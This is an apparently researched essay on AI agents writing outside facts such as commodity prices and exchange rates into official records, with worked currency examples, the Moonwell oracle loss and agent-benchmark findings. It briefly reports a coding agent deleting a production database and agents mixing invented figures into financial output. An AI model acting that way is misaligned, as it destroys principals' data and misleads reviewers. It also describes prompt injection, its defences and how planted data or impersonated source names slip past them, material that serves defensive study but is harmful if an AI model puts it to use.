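# Outside facts in official records: provenance and authority when AI agents write the entries

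## Records, outside facts and agents

An official record is an entry that an organisation treats as settled and acts on, such as a ledger line, a price list, a register or a court judgment. Many of these entries contain an external fact, which is a value or definition that the organisation takes from outside. Exchange rates, commodity prices, tax thresholds and legal definitions are common examples. Traditionally a person looked the fact up and wrote it down. AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to operate other software as well as produce text, can now do both.

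Whether a record is official depends mostly on who made it. The Society of American Archivists, in its dictionary entry *official record*, applies the term to a record that a person "acting within their designated capacity" creates, receives or sanctions. An older glossary from the same society quotes a stricter rule from an American legal encyclopedia that an entry made in a record book by an unauthorised person is void, and that no later statute can validate it. Even a correct entry can therefore be void. Everyday practice is looser. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), in *Characteristics of an Official Record*, accepts that a convenience copy becomes the record by default if it outlasts the original, so a record can become official without anyone deciding that it should. TxDOT also advises staff to treat doubtful cases as official.

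A system of record is the database or file that an organisation has designated to settle a given kind of fact. The Society of American Archivists' entry *system of record* describes it as the home of the official version, though copies may exist elsewhere. Under *Authoritative Data Source*, the US Department of Energy has staff consider the authoritative system the most accurate when two systems conflict over identity data. This convention can't make the data true, and an error in the system of record overrides a correct value anywhere else, so it matters a good deal who, or what, can write there.

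### From reading to writing

In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a tax example to explain the change from agents that only read records to agents that change them. One agent retrieves financial statements and estimates last quarter's revenue. If it makes a mistake, someone gets a wrong answer. A second agent reconciles discrepancies between the statements, applies the tax rules and files the return. Each of its steps changes a record and has immediate consequences, up to the submission of a legally binding document. In July 2026, the Columbia University group still described most data agents as read-only.

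The group's laboratory, DAPLab, illustrates the danger with dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS with a single call. A wrong price in a ledger is harder to notice than a missing database because it looks just like a right one. Ang and colleagues warn that failures in systems of record can spread before anyone detects them, which seems to fit errors like the wrong price better than obvious ones.

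Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Over roughly the last year of that period, the number of tool packages that could execute payments grew from 47 to 1,578.

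These figures support the claim that agents have much more power to change things than they had in 2024, but they don't measure how many ledger entries agents write. They count downloads, and nobody counted how often agents used the tools once installed. General tools for controlling a browser or a computer drove most of the growth, while packages for business, finance and customer service made up only 5% of downloads. Stein did find tools for tax filing and for generating legal documents, and there may be more in private systems, which the study could not cover.

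Some institutions already plan to treat agents' reading and writing differently. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of the data systems behind a physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in the United States, recommends giving agents broad read access within whatever the requester may see, and describes write operations as requiring "a different trust model". An agent there might draft a correction to a record but could not approve it. The division is sensible, but it can make reading seem harmless. That is misleading for external facts, because the value an agent writes is the value it has just read.

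### From a missing value to an entry

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer sells cable under a contract that ties the cable's price to that of copper, and an agent updates the firm's price list each month.

The agent finds the copper field empty, and its instructions do not name a source. It will probably not stop to ask, since developers build agents to work around such gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that in agentic settings the model is "expected to fill in details autonomously" while keeping side effects under control. So the agent uses a tool to search. As *AgentBound* (2025) describes the process, the model produces a structured instruction, other software interprets it and runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context, the text from which the model works.

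The agent gets back a handful of pages. One gives a price for immediate delivery, another gives a price for delivery in three months, and some carry a date. When the agent picks a figure, it also picks a source, though the set-up may not mark this as a decision. The figure is in dollars per pound and the price list uses dollars per tonne, so the agent multiplies by 2,204.6, rounds, and writes the result in the price column. If the list has no columns for the source and the as-of date (the date for which a value holds, which may differ from the date the agent fetched it), the agent records neither and goes on to the next row.

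By then the entry has lost its provenance, the account of where a piece of data came from, who produced it, when, and what happened to it on the way. A log of the search may survive, but the people and programs that use the price list will not normally open it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) divides an agent's work into interpreting a request, planning operations, putting results into words, remembering and acting. The main risk it identifies in the last two is that saved outputs outlive the request, and later work depends on them even as the underlying data changes. Here, another agent may read the copper price from the firm's list next quarter and treat it as the firm's own fact.

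A clerk with a web browser goes through the same steps and can lose the same information, but someone can ask the clerk a month later which website they used.

### Accurate, traceable, entitled

Suppose the copper price in the list is correct to the cent and a log records that it came from the New York futures exchange, but the contract specifies the London price. The entry is wrong even though its value is accurate and its origin is known. People often confuse three questions: whether the value is accurate, where it came from, and whether its source was entitled to settle the matter in this case. The third question concerns source authority, which is a source's standing to settle a given question for a given purpose.

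Each answer is independent of the others. If the agent had taken the London price without recording where it came from, the entry would be right but the firm could not show why. If the contract says that the published London price governs, that price applies even on a day when a trader can prove that copper sold for less.

Archivists have long made similar distinctions. InterPARES Trust, part of a long-running international research programme on digital records, divides *trustworthiness* into accuracy, reliability and authenticity. Accuracy has roughly its ordinary meaning; the InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) defines it as being correct, truthful and free of error or distortion, among other things. An authentic record is what it purports to be. A record is reliable, in the archivists' technical sense, only if someone with the proper authority made it in complete form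 by an established procedure.

The archival scheme comes close to the three questions but does not match them, because the authority in it belongs to the person making the record. A clerk authorised to update the price list can follow the procedure, complete the form and still copy the number from a hobbyist's website. However, in a passage that InterPARES Trust quotes, Duranti, Suderman and Todd (2008) assign sole responsibility for reliability to the individual or organisation that makes the record. By that standard, a firm could not shift responsibility to the website or the agent.

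Work on how language models judge sources uses "authority" more broadly. *AuthorityBench* (2026), which tests this ability, builds on the information scientist Patrick Wilson's idea of cognitive authority, the extra trust people give to sources they recognise as knowledgeable. It defines source authority as a property of the publisher, fixed before anyone reads the particular document. This definition helps in ranking search results, but it cannot settle the copper case, because both exchanges would score well. Similarly, when a customs rule names one exchange rate, a newer rate from a more eminent bank does not replace it.

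*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, comes closer by treating authority as a relation rather than a fixed level of knowledge, and by allowing that someone may have authority without expertise, or the reverse. But it is still about who is better placed to know. In record-keeping, authority often comes from a contract, a statute or a manager's decision, and a model cannot infer it from how knowledgeable a source appears.

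### Authority over facts and authority to instruct

In writing about AI agents, "authority" usually refers to whose instructions the agent should follow. OpenAI trains its models to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict, in the order "System > developer > user > tool". Tools rank last because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document and the model obeys it as though it came from the user.

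Much of agent security concerns this boundary between instructions and data. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) surveys one main family of defences. Spotlighting transforms untrusted text so that it cannot be mistaken for an authoritative instruction. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to follow instructions from only one of them. Two further methods train the model to give priority to the higher-ranking instruction or the authorised task. A false copper price gets past all of these defences because it is data and arrives where data is expected.

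*SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that has the same gap, even though it comes with a proof. The system gives each stored item a level of authority set by the channel it came through. Text from outside documents gets the level "description", and only an endorsement by a principal (someone the agent works for) can raise it. The proof shows that an attacker cannot get an item at that level used for any request that requires more than a description, whatever the text says and however many copies the attacker plants. This is a strong guarantee against commands hidden in documents, but a request for the price of copper presumably requires only a description, so the guarantee does not cover it.

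Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, separates the question of whether to follow instructions in a source from how far to believe its content. Claude should treat instructions inside search results, tool outputs and shared documents "as information rather than as commands". It should use judgment about how far to believe the content. For example, it might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This advice concerns the quality of sources, so it doesn't help in choosing between two reputable exchanges, which depends on the manufacturer's contract.

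A party with more of one kind of authority can even have less of the other. The London exchange should determine the copper price in this contract but have no power to tell the agent to make a payment. The manager who runs the agent may order the payment, but a price she types from memory is no substitute for the exchange's.

### The Wikipedia trial

Material from sources without official authority entered official texts before AI agents existed. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment to test whether Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions changed what later judges wrote.

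Ireland suited the trial because its lower courts must follow higher ones, so judgments routinely cite earlier cases, and because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases when the trial began. Professional norms also discouraged relying on Wikipedia. In a 2012 High Court judgment that the team quotes, the judge called it sensible of a lawyer not to rely on passages that cited Wikipedia.

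Law students and faculty wrote 154 articles, each summarising one Supreme Court decision. The team had paired the decisions beforehand by area of law, year and history of citation and press coverage. A random draw picked one article from each pair to go on Wikipedia, and the other 77 stayed unpublished. The chosen articles went online in three waves between April 2019 and May 2020. Because 66 of them were in the last wave, most had been online for only about seven months when the count ended in December 2020.

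| Citing court | Change in monthly citations per case | Average in the year before | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three courts | +0.122 (23%) | 0.52 | 0.074 |
| High Court | +0.129 (66%) | 0.193 | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | not given | 0.885 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | not given | 0.931 |

MIT News, in *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, reported the overall rise as statistically significant. The 2024 paper more cautiously calls it marginally significant. The result is firm only for the High Court, which accounts for the whole effect. That court hears witnesses and establishes the facts before applying the law, and it had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, against one for every 26 in the appeal courts. Thompson and colleagues suspect that people under time pressure turn to the handiest summary. That is plausible, but the study randomized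 articles, not workloads, and the High Court differs from the appeal courts in more than its backlog.

The team could also use the unpublished articles to test whether the judgments picked up the articles' wording. They compared weighted word counts in the judgments and the articles, and found that similarity rose for the published articles relative to the unpublished ones. It did so even after they removed direct quotations from the original decisions, which suggests that the students' own framing reached the judgments and that Wikipedia did more than point readers to the case. This evidence is weaker than the High Court citation count, with significance levels between 3.5% and 13.7%, and the measure does not show how much text carried over.

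It is also uncertain who was reading the Wikipedia articles. Citations that supported a judge's conclusion increased, while citations of cases that the judge set aside hardly changed. If only the opposing lawyers had been using Wikipedia, both would probably have increased. The team therefore thinks that judges or their staff used it directly at least some of the time. The statistical evidence for this difference is again marginal (p = 0.083), and the lawyers' filings, which might have settled the question, were not readily available.

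For the High Court judgments, the answers differ on accuracy, origin and entitlement. The team did not test whether the articles were accurate, though the precedents themselves were real and binding. On origin, a judgment names the Supreme Court decision, so a reader can look it up. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of AI-written encyclopedias, treats a citation as an act of deference to an outside authority. The judgment visibly defers to the right court, but it does not cite the Wikipedia article that helped bring the case to mind and perhaps supplied a phrase. On entitlement, Wikipedia's own disclaimer warns that people with the relevant expertise have not necessarily reviewed its content. An official text can thus cite a proper authority correctly even though an unacknowledged source influenced the choice of authority and the wording.

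The trial did not involve AI agents, and it would be a mistake to infer their behaviour from it. Its participants were choosing precedents and phrasing arguments, which is quite different from copying a number into a field. Thompson and colleagues did not show that the outcome of any case changed. The suspected cause may not apply to agents either, since they have no backlog of hearings, though their operators may limit how many searches they can run. Only tests on agents can establish whether they also favour the source that is easiest to reach.

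## How a correct figure becomes a wrong entry

Exchange rates pose the same problem as the two copper prices, because several institutions publish a euro-dollar rate every working day, each for a different use.

Suppose that on 21 May 2026 an agent at an American company has to enter an invoice for 100,000 euros in US dollars, and nobody has told it which exchange rate to use. The best-known option is the European Central Bank (ECB) reference rate, which was 1.1599 dollars to the euro that day, according to Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, which republishes the figure. The US Federal Reserve publishes its own rate for noon in New York, which FRED's *U.S. Dollars to Euro Spot Exchange Rate (DEXUSEU)* (2026) gives as 1.1589. Commercial banks quote separate rates for buying and selling. At 12:38 that day BTV (2026), an Austrian bank, was paying customers 1.1585 dollars for each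 euro they sold and charging 1.1685 dollars for each euro they bought.

| Rate for 21 May 2026 | Dollars per euro | Invoice in dollars | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB reference rate | 1.1599 | 115,990 | Books or reports whose rules name it |
| Federal Reserve noon rate | 1.1589 | 115,890 | US customs, where a certified rate applies |
| BTV, customer sells euros | 1.1585 | 115,850 | What the company gets if it is owed the money |
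| BTV, customer buys euros | 1.1685 | 116,850 | What the company pays if it owes the money |

If the company owes the money and buys its euros from BTV, it needs 860 dollars more than it would at the ECB rate. If it is owed the money, it ends up with 140 dollars less. The bank keeps the difference between its two rates, so no single figure could be right for both cases.

A US customs regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rates to be used*, generally allows only a "proclaimed rate or certified rate", regardless of what the company paid for its euros. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York certifies the noon rates for this purpose, according to the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*. The 1.1589 rate can therefore qualify and the ECB's 1.1599 can't, although the difference on this invoice is only 100 dollars. The agent would still have to find out whether a proclaimed rate takes precedence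 for the shipment.

Even "the rate on 21 May" is ambiguous, because sources set their rates at different times of day. BTV's rates are from before lunch, European central banks normally set the ECB's at about 14:10, and a noon rate from New York is from 18:00 Frankfurt time.

### Official rates that are out of date on purpose

Some authorities keep a rate fixed for weeks or months. Finnish Customs' *Currency conversion rates* (2026) set the dollar at 1.1845 to the euro for March 2026. Finland takes the ECB rate from the second-last Wednesday of one month and applies it throughout the next, so the March rate came from 18 February. By 31 March, the rate in the ECB's *Euro Foreign Exchange Reference Rates* (2026) had fallen to 1.1498. Goods invoiced at 118,450 dollars still had a customs value of 100,000 euros that day. An agent that replaced the March rate with the latest one would have declared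 about 103,018 euros.

For March 2026, the US Department of War's *Adjusting Rates of Exchange* (2026) lists two official euro rates in the same row of a table. The budget rate, which the department keeps for a whole budget year, is 1.0749 dollars per euro, and the month-end rate is 1.1494. The 100,000 euro invoice comes to 107,492 dollars at the budget rate and 114,943 dollars at the month-end rate.

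The US Treasury issues another set of rates so that all government agencies convert foreign currency the same way in their reports. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's archived explanation, *Treasury Reporting Rates of Exchange*, cites a law that gives the Treasury Secretary "sole authority" to set them. Agencies use each rate for three months, and the Treasury amends it if current rates move by 10% or more. A smaller gap can remain, and on this invoice it could exceed 11,000 dollars. The same document warns that these "are not current rates of exchange" and that agencies should not use them to value transactions affecting dollar appropriations. So a rate that has the force of law for an agency's reports can be the wrong one for its payments.

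### The ECB's disclaimer

The ECB does not recommend its own rate for paying an invoice. Its *Euro foreign exchange reference rates* page describes the rates as "published for information purposes only" and states that using them for transactions "is strongly discouraged". The ECB (2015) reinforced this message in December 2015, when it also announced that publication would move from about 14:30 to about 16:00 from July 2016. The method for setting the rates did not change, so a reference rate is now almost two hours old when it is published.

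The ECB has also helped people load the rates into their own systems. In August 2019 the ECB's *Euro foreign exchange reference rates* (2019) page included sample code in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. The code read the ECB's daily file and printed each rate, and a comment marked where developers could add code to insert the results "into your database".

This does not contradict the disclaimer, since storing a rate is not a transaction. But the comment mentions storing only the rate and the currency code. A developer who followed it literally would create a table with no date, no issuer and no warning against using the rates for payments.

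Other institutions can give the rates an authority that the ECB does not claim for them. Under a 1998 Spanish law on the introduction of the euro, the ECB rates that Banco de España republishes count as official exchange rates. Finnish Customs also bases its monthly rates on the ECB's rates. The figure 1.1599, which the ECB publishes as information, is therefore an official rate in Spain, and an agent could not learn this from the ECB's page.

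### What a value carries with it

To enter the rate correctly, the agent needs to know who issued it, for what purpose and as of what date. It also needs the unit, the direction of quotation (dollars per euro or euros per dollar) and the edition, meaning the version of the source it took the figure from.

In the euro example, the most damaging mistake is reversing the exchange rate. In May 2026 a currency website's page, *USD/EUR exchange rate* (2026), displayed "1 USD = 1,1628 EUR" and attributed the rate to the ECB for 15 May. The page offers its rate as a reference for accounting and contracts. The number, issuer and date were correct, but the ECB's rate was 1.1628 dollars per euro, as the National Bank of Slovakia's *ECB daily foreign exchange reference rates* (2026) confirms. An agent that trusted the website would divide the invoice by 1.1628 and enter 85,999 dollars, when the ECB rate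 gives 116,280.

Some sources have good reason to quote euros per dollar. Americans with money in foreign accounts may have to file a report known as the FBAR. Taxes for Expats' *FBAR exchange rate* explains that filers must convert their balances at the Treasury's rate for 31 December, not a bank rate or yearly average. For 2025, Expat Tax Online's *FBAR exchange rate for 2025 accounts (filed in 2026)* gives this rate as 0.851 euros per dollar, while the ECB's *Euro Foreign Exchange Reference Rates* (2025) gives 1.1750 dollars per euro for the same day. The two rates are nearly the same. Dividing 100,000 euros by the Treasury's figure gives 117,509 dollars, and multiplying by the ECB's gives 117,500. An agent that multiplies by the Treasury's figure instead gets 85,100 dollars.

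The edition can matter even when the issuer and the date are the same. For eight weeks from late November 2018, some of the ECB's PDF files of historical rates contained wrong figures for ten dates, while its web pages and data files were correct. A ledger note reading "ECB rate, 12 November 2018" would not show which version someone had copied.

BTV's sheet for 21 May also lists gold at "4.521,00" in dollars. In the German convention a dot separates thousands and a comma marks decimals, so the price is 4,521 dollars. A program with American settings might read it as about four and a half. The sheet gives the quantity only as the code XAU, which stands for one troy ounce, or about 31.1 grams. At that price a kilogram is worth about 145,350 dollars. An agent that assumed the ordinary ounce of 28.35 grams would enter about 159,470 dollars.

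A bare number leaves out the conditions attached to a threshold. US residents and citizens generally have to file an FBAR if their foreign accounts exceeded 10,000 dollars. According to Taxes for Expats' *FBAR filing requirements and deadlines*, the limit applies to the combined value of all the accounts at any point in the year. Someone with three accounts that each peaked at 4,000 dollars must report all three. If an agent stores only "FBAR threshold: 10,000", another program may test each account separately and find nothing to report.

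Errors in two values can also combine. Suppose someone's only foreign account peaked at 8,600 euros in 2025. At the Treasury's rate that is 10,106 dollars, so the owner has to file. If the program multiplies by 0.851 when it should divide, it gets 7,319 dollars and returns "no" for whether the owner has to file. The record would then contain only that "no", without the threshold or the rate.

### Stale values

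An agent may enter a rate that is no longer correct because it received an old copy of a source that has since been updated. One stored copy of the National Bank of Slovakia's *Denný kurzový lístok ECB* (2024), a daily rate sheet, dates from 20 November 2024 and gives 1.0562 dollars per euro, although its address is meant for the latest rates. An agent that received this copy on 21 May 2026 would enter a 100,000-euro invoice at 105,620 dollars, which is 10,370 dollars less than at the ECB rate for 21 May.

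An error that large might attract attention. But the Oldenburgische Landesbank's *Devisenkursinformation* (2025), a German bank's rate sheet, lists a middle rate of 1.1574 in a copy dated 26 November 2025. That rate would put the invoice at 115,740 dollars, only 250 dollars from the ECB figure six months later, so a check for implausible values would be unlikely to flag the entry. Both sheets show their dates, so comparing the sheet's date with the invoice's would catch either mistake, but only if the agent kept the date when it extracted the rate.

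A source can also stop publishing a figure. The ECB last issued a reference rate for the Russian rouble on 1 March 2022, then suspended the rate because it could no longer set a representative one. An agent that looks for the latest ECB rouble rate can find a genuine rate that is more than four years old. The right figure for customs declarations in March 2026 was 90.6502 roubles per euro, which Finnish Customs determined itself, as it does for any currency without an ECB rate.

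Telling the agent to use the newest value would not solve the problem, because that would give the wrong answer for Finnish customs. The agent needs to check how long the applicable rule keeps a value in force. All of these mistakes can happen without anyone tampering with a source, though someone who wanted to plant a false rate could make it look like one of them.

### Moonwell, February 2026

A similar mistake caused a large loss at Moonwell, a lending service that runs as a set of programs on public blockchains. Its users deposit one crypto asset as collateral and borrow another. The programs can't access market prices directly, so they depend on an oracle, a component that supplies values from outside. When the reported value of a borrower's collateral falls too low for the loan, other users can repay some of the debt and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation.

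One of the assets that Moonwell accepted was cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that represents ether (ETH) on deposit earning rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH is worth somewhat more than one ether. Its dollar price is the product of two figures:

cbETH price in dollars = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)

The first figure was about 1.12. Since cbETH was trading at about 2,200 dollars, the second must have been about 1,960. On Sunday 15 February the oracle began to supply the first figure alone. According to Moonwell's account, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate" and so reported a price of about 1.12 dollars. The ratio was accurate, but the oracle labelled it with the wrong unit.

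A liquidator could now repay about a dollar of someone's debt and receive a token worth $2,200. Bots and people rushed to do so, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the market price but only about $1,230 at the oracle's price. Many borrowers lost most or all of their cbETH collateral, while the liquidators had repaid very little of the borrowers' debt. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans without enough collateral behind them.

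Moonwell's monitoring detected the discrepancy, and the service sharply reduced its limits on new deposits and loans. Accounts differ on how much this helped. Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) describes "four minutes of chaos" and reports that all 1,096 tokens had gone before the borrowing limit came down. Protos reports that liquidations of existing positions continued afterwards. Moonwell could not quickly correct the price, because any change to the oracle required five days of voting and waiting that nobody could bypass. Such delays normally protect users from sudden or malicious changes, but this one kept the wrong price in place. The error had apparently passed through the same process. MEXC's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* links the liquidations to a governance proposal, MIP-X43.

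Besides the bad debt, liquidations between 14 and 18 February left about 181 borrowers with net losses of 2.68 million dollars, according to the recovery plan that MEXC describes. Moonwell proposed to pay compensation over 12 months.

Much of the public argument was about whether a person or an AI had written the code. A human contributor had submitted the faulty change with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. A security auditor at first blamed the model, then softened the criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, as Web3 Is Going Just Great reports. The auditor still faulted the project's testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, whom Protos quotes, also said that Moonwell had "no test case for price sanity" and that automated tests catch errors like this whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error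 Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, contains an AI-written assessment that classes the case as an AI incident because AI helped to write the code, while accepting that a human could have introduced the flaw.

The case for blaming the testing is stronger. Even a crude comparison with the market would have exposed a price that was 99.95% too low, while a co-author label does not show which lines the model wrote or whether a person told it which feed to use. Moonwell had also had trouble with its oracles before. It took on 1.7 million dollars of bad debt in October 2025, when its price feeds and the exchanges disagreed, and 3.7 million in November, when a hack of another service, Balancer, disrupted one of its feeds. None of the reports attributes those losses to AI. But critics pointed out that the contributor's profile showed more than 1,000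 code changes in a week, and it is hard to see how anyone could have reviewed that many closely. If AI assistance made that pace possible, it may have contributed to the failure even if the model did not write the faulty line.

The mistake at Moonwell was in the fixed rule for turning outside values into a price, so the oracle repeated it in every report. No agent was looking up the prices. An agent that does a new lookup for each rate may make a different mistake each time, which is harder to find with one test.

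### Errors that carry forward

The Moonwell error came to light quickly because strangers could make money from it. Nobody has the same incentive to look for a wrong invoice in a company's books.

Suppose the agent used the reversed rate from the currency website on 15 May and recorded that the company owed 85,999 dollars. On 21 May the company pays BTV 116,850 dollars for the 100,000 euros. The accounting software records the difference, 30,851 dollars, as an exchange-rate loss. With the correct rate for 15 May, the loss would have been 570 dollars. Every entry balances, because double-entry bookkeeping checks only that the two sides of an entry agree, not that the rate is correct. The invoice no longer appears in the books as unpaid, and to anyone who reviews the currency losses, this one will look like the result of a fall in the dollar that week.

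In 2025, a test called AccountingBench examined this kind of build-up directly. Penrose, which sells AI accounting software, had models close a real business's books month after month, starting each month from the previous month's results. The best models stayed close to an accountant's figures in the early months, then drifted away as their mistakes carried forward. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but few later tests have used the same design.

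Newer accounting tests mostly score tasks one at a time, so they can indicate how often mistakes get into the books but not how those mistakes grow afterward. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models reconcile accounts, post transactions and produce reports across 160 tasks. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average.

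A model can meet some of a task's criteria without completing the task. The team ran each task eight times, and no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right in at least one run. The highest share that any model got right in all eight runs was 2.6%, or about four tasks. For monthly work, the second figure is more worrying, because a company can't tell in advance which month's attempt will be wrong. These scores date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. There is also reason for caution because Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data and expert-written evaluations, built the test with Ramp, a seller of finance software, and outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks.

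The kind of mistake is also changing. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), an October test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, compared 12 Claude and GPT agents with eight that used models from other developers. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer errors in constructing the spreadsheets but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgment. These last two causes accounted for 85% of their faulty attempts, compared with 52% for the other group. In one example, agents used simple interest when the task called for the Canadian compound method. In another, they paid a full monthly salary twice a month.

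Choosing the wrong euro rate is a mistake of the same sort, since the arithmetic can be perfect. *MBABench-2.0* did not test the choice of outside sources, so it does not show that stronger models are no better at it. But it does give a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear as models get better at building spreadsheets. The test also shows how a fault can grow within a single task. One agent built the required daily balance sheet incorrectly and ended up with a cash figure that was wrong by about 47 million.

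Agents can also make an error harder to correct later. *FrontierFinance* (April 2026), a test of long financial tasks, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were good at extracting information from documents but poor at building auditable financial models. Their output sometimes mixed unsupported or invented figures with valid results. Both agents also often replaced formulas with fixed numbers, so the spreadsheets looked complete but nobody could update them. If the invoice line contains only the number 85,999, instead of a formula that multiplies 100,000 by a rate stored in another cell, correcting the rate won't correct the invoice.

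## How agents choose between sources

An agent that has not been told which euro rate to use has to choose a page to copy it from. The choice depends on how the search engine ranks the pages, what the results show of each one, what the model has learned about the source's name, and what the prompt asks for. Some models answer from memory without searching. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, put questions about government services to ten models. One model ran a search for 13.5% of the questions, and another did so for nearly all of them.

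### Ranking and snippets

An agent that searches the web sees very little of each page at first. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which each search returned up to ten results in the search engine's order. Each result had a title, a short extract (the snippet) and a web address, and the agents could not open the pages. Many working agents can open pages, but they still have to choose which ones to open from much the same information.

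Agents can choose poor sources that rank high in search results over better ones that rank lower. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that early versions of its research agents regularly chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank well, over more authoritative but lower-ranked sources such as academic PDFs. Human testers noticed the problem, and adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped, though Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement.

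The right institution may also have more than one page for the same figure. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a small test from June 2025, in which two data specialists asked chatbots and search tools how much the UK economy grew in each quarter of 1973. The current figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) are 4.9% for the first quarter and 0.2% for the second. ChatGPT answered 5.0% and 0.1%, apparently from an older ONS page whose data stop in 2018. That page and the current one have almost identical addresses, and both were still online. In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Jaan Nellis, one of the testers, said that most of the errors came from search algorithms picking old pages.

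Ranking can't explain all of the errors, because Google's search summary gave badly wrong figures even though the correct ONS page was the first result below it. The test used one question and a few attempts per tool, and the products have since changed, so it doesn't show how often this happens now. But the risk of picking up an old edition remains. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that AI tools have no built-in way to detect that a source has been revised or withdrawn, and that an answer may omit the reference period, the revision note and even the name of the institution.

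### The same text under different names

Researchers must hold everything else constant to measure how much a source's name matters. Khan, Amani and colleagues did this with twelve models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (February 2026), covering news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops.

The researchers ran two kinds of test. In the direct test, they asked a model which of two sources was better. In the indirect test, they asked it to choose between two items with the same meaning but different sources. With news, for example, the model had to pick the story with the higher journalistic standards. They showed each pair in both orders and matched every source against every other, so a model that judged only the content should have chosen each source about half the time.

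Larger models had stronger preferences between sources, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which sources were better. The models' answers in the direct test were often a poor guide to their choices in the indirect test. A firm therefore has to watch its agent work to find out which sources it will use, rather than ask it which ones it trusts.

The preferences also changed with the subject. When recommending seminar readings, the models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but 19% for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is roughly what a sensible person would do, and it counts against the idea that models simply pick the most famous name. There were odd exceptions, such as a physics and mathematics journal that ranked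 above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. They were less consistent with other credentials. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when choosing between stories. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age in years than to its founding date, although the two convey the same information.

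A further test used real news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, models chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried those outlets' names. An instruction not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

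### Recognition and impersonation

A source's reputation helps only if the model recognises the source. Khan and colleagues found that many models ranked a news outlet similarly whether they saw its name, its web address or its social media account, as long as these looked alike. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X account name, @apfactcheck, and 51% under that account's address. A model with no preference would choose it about 50% of the time, so the outlet had lost almost all the benefit of its reputation.

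A model could overlook an official source in the same way if the data sit at an address it doesn't associate with the issuer. Mistakenly trusting an impostor is more dangerous. If models recognise sources by how their names look, someone could register a name that resembles a trusted one and benefit from its reputation. Khan and colleagues raise impersonation as a risk. It would make planted pages more effective, but ordinary software can reduce the problem by checking that an address exactly matches the issuer's.

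### When the worse item wins

In a real search, different sources rarely offer identical items. Song and colleagues gave twelve agent models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers, and let them search the web. Most were smaller or cheaper models, but several were recent, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The team removed the source's name and address before a separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The team then compared results from different sources that met the same requirements. It reran each search, rotating the results so that each appeared once in each position, and calculated a preference score for each source from the agents' choices. A score of +10 means that the agent is expected to select the source's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average source.

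Every model favoured some sources and avoided others in all three areas. For the four most common sources in each area, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs showed a statistically significant preference. The median score was +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. Preferences differed even between quite similar businesses. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

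The team examined pairs in which one item met exactly one more requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected just one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. With the sources reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

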